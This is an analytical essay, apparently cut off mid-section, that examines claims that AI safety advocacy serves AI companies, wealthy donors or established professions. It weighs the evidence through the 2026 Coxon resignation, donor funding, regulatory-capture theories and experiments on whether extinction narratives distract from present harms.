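# Do elite interests drive opposition to AI? Claims about motive in the AI safety debate and how to test them

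## Who says that AI safety serves elites, and what the charge means

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) also argue about one another's motives. AI safety advocacy is public or political work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, warnings, regulation or slower development. Some of its opponents say it serves the companies that build AI, or a handful of rich donors. Opposition to AI development is broader and includes any effort to slow, limit or stop the building of AI systems or data centres. Some people think it protects professions that AI might replace. Safety advocates reply that their critics speak for an industry that pays them. These are all claims about interests, meaning what a person or group stands to gain or lose, such as money, a job, status or power, depending on which view prevails.

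The debate reached its largest audience in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its chief rival, OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon added that this was no "marketing stunt", a response to sceptics who had long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Four days later the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The leaders who spoke included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

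Some replied that the alarm was staged. David Sacks, a venture investor who co-chairs President Trump's science council, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump attributed efforts to limit AI to a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). He also asked in a post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Shalev 2026, *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*). Trump meant the question to raise suspicion, but someone who trusts the company leaders could ask it as a reason to believe them.

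### From the open letters of 2023 to the 2026 election

Two public appeals about AI risk in 2023 drew different accusations of self-interest, depending on who had signed them. In March an open letter called for a six-month halt to training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk signed it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not (Semafor, *The AI factions of Silicon Valley*, 2023). Some people in the industry suggested that Musk, who was reportedly about to start an AI company, wanted time to catch up (ITPro Today, *Doomsday to Utopia*). Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to NPR, and suspicion shifted to the market leaders. Marc Andreessen, co-founder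 of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the regulation sought by people alarmed about AI could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and free software (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

In November 2025, Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the donor version of the charge its best-known name. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI ("doomer" is a derisive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money, more than $1 billion by her count, to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried,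 the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she concluded that the movement was "top down".

Weiss-Blatt's map shows who funds the organisations. Sacks went beyond what it can support and claimed that the funding had changed what the public thinks. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. Such a gap can have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of the donors' movement, objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to repeat the donors' fears. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation and by far the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, told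 Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wants the benefits of AI.

Several sides of the AI debate spent money on the US midterm elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must disclose their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts this spending by faction. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit with roots in Democratic campaign technology. Leading the Future, a network funded by Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Public First, with money from Anthropic, backed Democrats, who won, and Republicans, who mostly lost. Two other groups set out to punish candidates close to the AI industry, and all their targets lost. But most of those targets were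 Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

Company leaders have meanwhile kept asking for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day at the start of December.

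### The camps and their accusations

Gage counts six factions, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, more than the two sides many readers expect. Distinguishing five camps is enough to follow the accusations.

The AI companies build the most capable models and compete hard with one another, even as their leaders warn that AI is dangerous. They do not form a political bloc. Brockman helps fund a network that says regulation entrenches incumbents, while Anthropic funds one that wants binding rules for the leading developers soon.

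Venture investors such as Andreessen and Sacks want few rules, and one federal law in place of many state laws. They describe the safety camp as a front for either the big AI laboratories or a few philanthropists. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that after Coxon's resignation, "All-In", the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, spent much of an episode on the idea of an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

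Safety groups and their donors think advanced AI could cause catastrophes as severe as human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects (existential risk). The groups' main private funders have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Safety groups accuse their critics of taking industry money. For example, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), in Model Republic, a publication of the industry watchdog the Midas Project, describes probable payments to online influencers for articles that included attacks on "AI doomers".

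AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about people. Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, is among the best known. Many of these researchers think talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from present harms.

Populists on the left and right object to the power that AI gives a few firms and their owners. Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, agree on little else but shared a stage in Washington on 15 September to push for curbs on AI, as Shalev reported. One of the punitive election groups in Gage's guide says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic", whichever laboratory it comes from.

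Some accusations cross these lines. In September a Trump political adviser wrote in a memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the builders of its network. The memo then circulated in the White House and was obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. They also quoted a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. Amodei has denied being a member. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, saw the result as a general lack of trust, including in safety advocates from inside the industry.

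### Four ways an interest can go together with a view

An accusation of this kind usually starts from the facts that a person holds a view and that the person, or whoever pays them, gains if the view prevails. This combination can arise in several quite different ways.

Suppose Clara speaks for a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI. A donor who fears AI pays her salary, and she tells reporters that the danger is grave. She may be lying to keep her job, and privately think the risk is negligible. Or she may believe what she says because of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. She might then share alarming experimental results the same morning but look for flaws in reassuring ones, without realizing that her employer would have no purpose if AI were safe.

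If a selection effect explains why Clara's pay and her view go together, she formed the view as a student, when nobody paid her for it, and the nonprofit hired her because she held it. Nobody changed their mind. The match could also be a coincidence. In that case, the nonprofit wanted someone who could run a press office and never asked what she thought about AI, and she would have reached the same opinion working for a museum.

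Suppose Martin, a partner in a firm that owns shares in AI companies, writes that fear of AI is overblown. If he is lying, his confidential letters to clients list loss of control over AI among the serious risks. If he is a motivated reasoner, he has written no such letters, but he scrutinizes every forecast of disaster and readily accepts every forecast of growth because his fund needs the growth. If selection explains his view, at twenty he already thought the idea of runaway machines was silly, and the firm's founders like to hire optimists. If it is coincidence, the firm hired him for his knowledge of electricity markets, and he would be writing the same articles had he stayed at the power company.

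A payroll record or a newspaper quotation would look the same in all four versions of Clara, but a listener should treat her differently in each. If she lies, her word on the subject is worthless. If her salary biases her reasoning, her arguments may still be good, but anyone relying on her overall judgement should discount it. If the nonprofit selected her for her views, her judgement is as good as it was before she took the job, but it would be a mistake to count her and her colleagues as independent voices. Fifty employees who agree are evidence of whom the donor chose to hire, and only weak evidence of what fifty independent people would conclude. Coincidence is no reason to discount her judgement. Real cases will often be mixtures. An organisation may hire Clara for a sincere belief, and ten years later her mortgage may make that belief hard to give up.

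The attacks on Coxon mix these histories. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with AI ventures of his own, made the fullest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He traced Coxon's links to effective altruism, including a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, to the years before Coxon joined any AI company. Yet Goertzel also wrote that Coxon's concern "seems heartfelt". He describes a believer who went to work in the laboratories, which is close to a selection effect, whereas a word like "orchestrated" suggests lying. Later, Pirate Wires, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm for prominent safety advocates had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. If the sources are right, he was not candid about how he got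 the interviews. But people also hire publicists to promote sincere beliefs, so the report does not establish why he holds his.

None of the four histories settles whether advanced AI is dangerous. Clara could be lying about a risk that happens to be real.

### Three meanings of "elite"

An elite is a group with far more money, official power, expert authority or media access than most people. Accusers seldom say which of these they mean, and the omission helps their case considerably.

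With the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", Sacks charges that a few very rich people paid for a movement. Andreessen had a different elite in mind when he attacked "the nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites, for fewer people", a line from his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that Prospect quoted. He is among the richest investors in the technology industry, so he can hardly mean the wealthy. He means people with cultural or expert authority, who decide which opinions count as respectable. The White House memo makes a similar charge when it describes a cultish movement out of touch with mainstream America. People can also belong to an elite by holding office. Andreessen now sits on the president's science council with Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, as Basu noted, so he has both office and wealth while he campaigns against an elite of opinion.

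Whether AI safety is an elite cause depends on whether "elite" refers to money, authority or political office. The claim is largely true of money, at least for the organised groups, if Weiss-Blatt traced their funding correctly. It has some truth for authority, since heads of AI companies and well-known scientists have signed the warnings. For political office, it was mostly false in the federal executive of September 2026, where the president was calling the danger a hoax. The wider picture for office is mixed, because Sanders holds a Senate seat and former president Barack Obama had asked the government to act.

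The claim does not hold in any of the three senses when it is extended from AI safety advocacy to opposition to AI in general. By Gage's tally, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 and went against the industry in 40. Those majorities were not made up of billionaires, officials or professors, regardless of who funded the campaigns.

There are four separate charges to examine. The first is that AI safety advocacy serves AI companies, because the rules it seeks would burden their smaller rivals and its warnings advertise the power of their products. The second is that it serves a few wealthy donors, whose money has given their fears a place in politics they would not otherwise have. The third is that established professions and institutions resist AI to protect their income and authority. The fourth is that critics of AI safety speak for the AI industry,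 which pays them or stands to profit from what they say.

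## The case that AI safety advocacy serves companies and wealthy donors

In the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several writers attributed alarm about AI to what AI companies stood to gain from it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked in The Intercept why "three multibillionaire tech CEOs" would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, wrote in Byline Times that AI firms were "invoking unproven extinction warnings" to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The anti-monopoly writer Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accused executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while asking to govern themselves.

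All three think that talk of catastrophe serves the companies, but they differ over how. It might advertise the product, distract from harm that AI already does, or lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. These explanations often appear in the same article, but the last two are in tension, because a company that talks about extinction to escape regulation should not want the talk to lead to a licensing law. Critics can resolve this by saying that the companies want to trade one kind of rule for another, for instance by accepting safety tests they already know how to pass in return for fewer duties on bias or copyright. This version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss, though few critics state it so precisely.

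### Warnings as advertising

Most firms play down the dangers of what they sell. Proponents of the advertising argument say AI is an exception because only a very powerful machine could threaten civilisation, so every warning also promotes the product. They claim that AI companies issue warnings because they know customers and investors will believe the product is powerful and spend accordingly.

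Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied this reasoning to Sam Altman, who had called the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. It explained his choice of words with the quotation "The paranoia is the marketing." Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to her university's Tech Policy Lab (*AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".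 Stoller thinks the leading AI companies are probably unprofitable and face cheap Chinese competition, which would give them a strong reason to keep investors excited.

Nobody has shown that the warnings bring in investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found no evidence for it. They are mostly academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and so has a stake in the answer. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, because it attracted investors and the rush of investment frightened people.

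The events of September 2026 also do not look much like a successful attempt to raise valuations. Lennard herself noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, and Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public at that moment. A few days of share prices prove little, and a company might accept a short fall for the sake of a longer-lasting reputation. But if the warnings are meant to raise valuations, we should expect them to do so at least some of the time.

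One critic's own comparison with the nuclear industry also raises a difficulty for this argument. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, points out that the nuclear industry always minimised the danger of catastrophe. He presents the contrast as a sign of how cunning the AI companies are, but it could equally suggest that they are not following a commercial strategy at all. If warning of catastrophe were good for business, nuclear companies had decades to discover this. AI companies also don't all behave alike. Meta, too, stood to gain if people thought AI was powerful, yet Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, dismissed much of the speculation about future AI and wanted attention on current problems.

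The argument applies less well to advocates outside the companies. A nonprofit that campaigns for a moratorium has no model to sell. Its campaign may still give the companies free publicity, just as denouncing a film can draw people to see it. But that would be an unwelcome side effect, not evidence of whom the nonprofit works for.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

People who study AI's current harms have made the distraction argument for years. Hanna and Bender make it in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Lennard's 2026 version avoids guessing at motives, so on her account executives can be sincere and still benefit. She writes that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" known harms, and that it came up again just as opposition to data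 centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with American cigarette manufacturers, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He says AI executives use a different method, talking about potential threats instead of disputing the evidence of current harm. US government and European Commission documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

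The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but the companies had other arguments against the Act. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, record that Google asked European lawmakers to exempt open-source software, arguing that it is critically important to innovation. The final law contains such an exemption. A company that can weaken a law by appealing to innovation does not need to mention extinction. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

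Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that politicians have adopted the companies' focus on the distant future. Their examples come from the United States, where Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms, but add that executives in most industries dominate debates about their products, usually by minimising the risks. They also accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of an AI system may think this would achieve nothing.

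Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to groups that saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms, or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

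The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If paying more attention to one risk means paying less to others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings in scale points, followed by a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Because that many tests would produce a few low p-values by chance, the table uses the p-values they adjusted for this.

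| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but after adjustment the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result, although it included no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one. The only clearly significant effect on immediate harms, in the first experiment, was in the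 opposite direction. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

So reading about extinction does not seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes after they read five headlines. The experiments did not measure the effect of months of coverage. They also used rating scales, which let people raise one worry without lowering another, whereas a legislative committee with time for two hearings has to choose between issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether existential risk has displaced present harms from official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

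Yew and Judge explain most precisely how that could happen in government. Both work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety institute founded partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and Yew is also at Brown University, so their criticism comes from inside the field. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a company can use technology to reduce the burden the law places on it. For instance, a company can encrypt data to try to put that data outside the reach of privacy law. It can also use technology to influence which laws get written, and Yew and Judge think safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, have become a way to do this.

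Critics describe a cycle that begins when companies promise to add safeguards if an evaluation finds that a model has reached a dangerous level. The companies present the evaluations as rigorous enough to support this promise, but call the science of evaluation "nascent" when a legislature proposes binding rules. Dario Amodei wrote about a California bill in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help pay for more research on evaluations, partly through a joint AI Safety Fund. Critics argue that this research makes the tests look more scientific, so voluntary promises based on them look more like an adequate substitute for law.

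Both descriptions of evaluations could be true, since a test might be good enough to justify a precaution and still too crude to put into a statute. Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and their argument does not depend on the companies lying. Their evidence is a collection of company statements and policy documents, which shows what companies asked for but not what lawmakers would have done without those requests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says that concern about extinction strengthened governments' ties to technology companies, because most of the safety work that followed was voluntary and led by industry.

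This is a serious charge against the companies, and it explains why a critic might distrust the phrase "AI safety" when a company uses it. It is much weaker against independent advocates, because many of them want binding rules, which the companies in this account are trying to avoid.

### Rules that keep out smaller rivals

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. In its simplest form it works through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires $5 million of testing and legal work before anyone may release a new model. That is a negligible expense for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but a start-up that has raised $10 million must spend half of it before making its first sale, and its investors may back out. The large company would then have one fewer competitor, which would be worth more to it than the $5 million it spent.

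Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico, in remarks that The New American repeated, that a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Conservatives later used the same reasoning to attack Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that the company can afford staff to understand and follow complicated rules, whereas a ten-person start-up cannot.

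In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf says he thinks AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that draws on Metcalf, lists three conditions that make capture more likely in an industry such as AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A regulator who cannot tell whether a test of a model is adequate will probably ask the model's developers, who may recommend the test they already use. The risks of AI could still be real even if companies capture the rules meant to reduce them. Metcalf argues for caution in writing safety rules and examines several proposals for making capture less likely.

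Capture also does not require anyone to be dishonest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition he called bootleggers and Baptists. His example was the laws in parts of the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable public reason for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day each week without legal competition. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other.

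The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers. It calls many advocates "undoubtedly sincere" but argues that they lead legislators to think of AI mainly as a source of danger, which allows industry lobbyists to shape the details of any rules that follow. Some developers may share the advocates' fears, but the result for consumers would be the same as if the industry had lobbied alone.

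This is a much better argument than the accusation that safety groups are fronts, because it holds even if the groups are sincere. But it is little help in judging whether a rule is good. Closing shops on Sundays might have reduced drinking even though it enriched bootleggers. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a law that prevented one would be worth having even if it protected OpenAI's market share. The argument is still a reason to look closely at who bears the cost of a proposed rule.

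Whether a safety rule favours established companies depends on how it is written. A rule that applies to every developer burdens small ones most, while one that applies only to the largest and most expensive models burdens the established companies and exempts their small rivals. Newsom objected to the Californian bill partly because it concentrated on the biggest models and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, which is roughly the opposite of the complaint about barriers to entry. A rule with a size threshold could still favour established companies, because start-ups hope to grow past the threshold and, as R Street points out, large firms may use their expertise to influence how the law sorts developers into categories.

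Yandle's model also requires bootleggers who want the rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, and evidence of companies seeking protective regulation would support its case. Yet it concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, which differs from the capture that critics of safety advocacy describe. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, likewise treat the industry's influence over regulation and public debate as a threat to the rule of law.

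Still, a company might oppose costly rules and support the few that suit it. The Nation accused Altman of doing both at nearly the same time in 2023, when he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned law and also proposed a system that would favour firms able to pay for safety work. Finding out which the companies usually do requires looking at their lobbying on actual bills.

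The theories of capture also disagree about the remedy. R Street would rather leave AI to insurers, voluntary standards bodies and other private arrangements, because firms find it harder to capture several competing rule-makers than one government agency. Yew and Judge think industry-controlled voluntary standards are what companies are trying to get. If getting strict rules and getting no rules both count as a company capturing the regulator, the term no longer separates one outcome from another. People who allege capture should therefore say in advance which rule they would accept as a win for the public.

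### The donors and the field they paid for

The charge against donors need not involve AI companies. Critics claim that a few rich people, most of them connected with effective altruism, feared advanced AI before most of the public had thought about it, and paid for institutions to spread the fear. Those institutions trained researchers, placed staff in government and helped journalists cover the subject. They conclude that without the money, AI catastrophe would be a much smaller political issue. Stoller describes the movement as a "quasi-religious order" whose members think "a cadre of hyper-rational elites can guide humanity".

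Much of the factual part of this case is true. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community founded on ideas from effective altruism. It grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and its members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. The study's main contribution is to show how recruitment and research reinforced each other. Someone might read the arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accepted them, and then produce research that drew in new recruits. Agreement among people recruited this way should not count as agreement among independent people.

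In a widely noticed Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon argued that this network could push "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda, crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies tied to the network. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded new policy groups also had links to effective altruism.

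Open Philanthropy disputed the description of its role. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowship, was a separate organisation. Its founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then created their own legal entity to pay the fellows. Levine rejected the suggestion that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing them. His response answers the accusation of direct control, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about influence. Open Philanthropy had supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and a donor can exert influence by funding an organisation with similar priorities, without choosing its fellows.

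Selection probably explains most of the match between the funders' views and the fellows', since someone already worried about AI is more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy. But the fellow still affects the office, because a senator's overworked staff will hear more about whatever interests a colleague who costs them nothing. Scientific societies have also sent fellows to Congress for decades so that it would hear more about science. The questions that deserve scrutiny are how much of the free advice comes from one source and whether people worried about other harms can offer the same.

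Donors have also supported journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms and says that funders have no control over the coverage. Here too, a donor could influence what journalists write about without influencing any particular article, because a newspaper with an extra AI reporter will publish more about AI. Showing that the money made the coverage more alarming would require comparing these reporters' articles with those of their colleagues.

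Payments to online video makers are easier to connect with an effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were approaching science educators and people who already made videos about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The money clearly bought an audience that ControlAI had not attracted by itself. The view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds, and some of the presenters may have agreed with the message before anyone paid them. The other side also pays for attention. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) cited a WIRED report that marketing agencies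 had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to promote warnings about China from the industry-friendly group Build American AI.

Open Philanthropy answered David Sacks by saying that the work it supports is nonpartisan. That answer rejects the charge that the donors had an improper purpose. It leaves undisputed that a few people supplied much of the money, which Open Philanthropy could not plausibly deny. The evidence about fellowships and videos suggests that the donors paid to get attention for a view that they and their grantees already held. That is a real form of power, and most people with unusual fears cannot afford it. But donors to almost any cause do the same, and it is quite different from paying people to say what they do not believe.

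### What the donors own

The accusation is stronger if the donors also expect to profit. Two of the most important donors have owned shares in AI companies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and that Moskovitz had taken part. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Anthropic's value has risen so much since 2021 that even a small part of that round could be worth a great deal.

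Someone who owns part of Anthropic gains when the company grows and when investors trust it. He would like rules that Anthropic can meet more cheaply than its rivals, and he would probably like customers to think of it as the responsible choice. He should not want a moratorium on training powerful models, strict liability for the damage they cause, or a public too frightened to use them. His shares therefore give him a reason to fund moderate safety work and to avoid the campaigns that would hurt the company most.

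Tallinn's conduct only partly fits this argument. He signed the March 2023 letter, and the pause it asked for would eventually have held Anthropic back too. A critic could answer that the pause would have given Anthropic time to catch up with OpenAI, an argument people also made about Elon Musk and his company. But this would be an awkward plan for a shareholder, because it would halt his own company's main activity and depend on the halt ending at the right time.

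The suspicion has slightly more support in Moskovitz's case. Some campaigners for a pause have complained that institutions in the effective altruism movement will not pay for public campaigns because they fear losing influence inside AI companies. One would expect an investor in Anthropic to prefer quiet research and policy work to mass protest, but one would expect the same of a cautious donor who thinks that people inside the companies can make them safer. We cannot tell from his grants alone which he is. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic holding into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, which would remove most of his personal financial interest in the share price. The charity that received the shares would still have a financial interest, since its future budget would depend on them.

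That problem may grow. Stoller predicted that Anthropic going public would create many "AI doomer billionaires and millionaires" among its staff. If they give generously to safety groups, the groups will depend on wealth that came from a company they are supposed to criticise. Even without instructions from donors, an employee of such a group could see that a harsh report on Anthropic might reduce next year's donations.

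So far the field has not noticeably spared Anthropic from criticism. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. The centre's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

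The centre had received grants from Open Philanthropy and had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. But a front for Anthropic would be unlikely to tell the public that the company was unsafe while the company was preparing to sell its shares. The statement criticising Anthropic is therefore good evidence against the crudest form of the charge, that safety advocates act on the company's behalf. It is weaker evidence that they have no commercial interests at all. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised Musk's AI company xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The signers also included people who want AI to develop faster and have their own reasons to attack a company that asks for regulation. Nor does the statement refute the argument about bootleggers and Baptists, because Anthropic could still profit from a rule even if the rule's supporters dislike the company.

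## The case that established professions and institutions resist AI to protect themselves

Many people who oppose AI take no money from donors and own no shares in AI companies, but they may have another reason to want it to fail. If a chatbot can draft a contract, mark an essay or counsel a depressed person, people who do that work could lose income, the value of a licence, or the respect that comes with a rare skill. Critics say they oppose AI for this reason and talk about patients, pupils or the truth because it sounds better.

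People made similar accusations long before AI, and economists have tried to work out when a powerful group will block a technology that would make its society richer.

### Why a ruler might refuse to grow richer

In the nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary at first resisted railways and factories, although even a selfish ruler could expect more tax from a richer country. To explain why a government would hold back industry, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) proposed in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that these rulers feared losing power in the upheaval, along with the income that power brought them.

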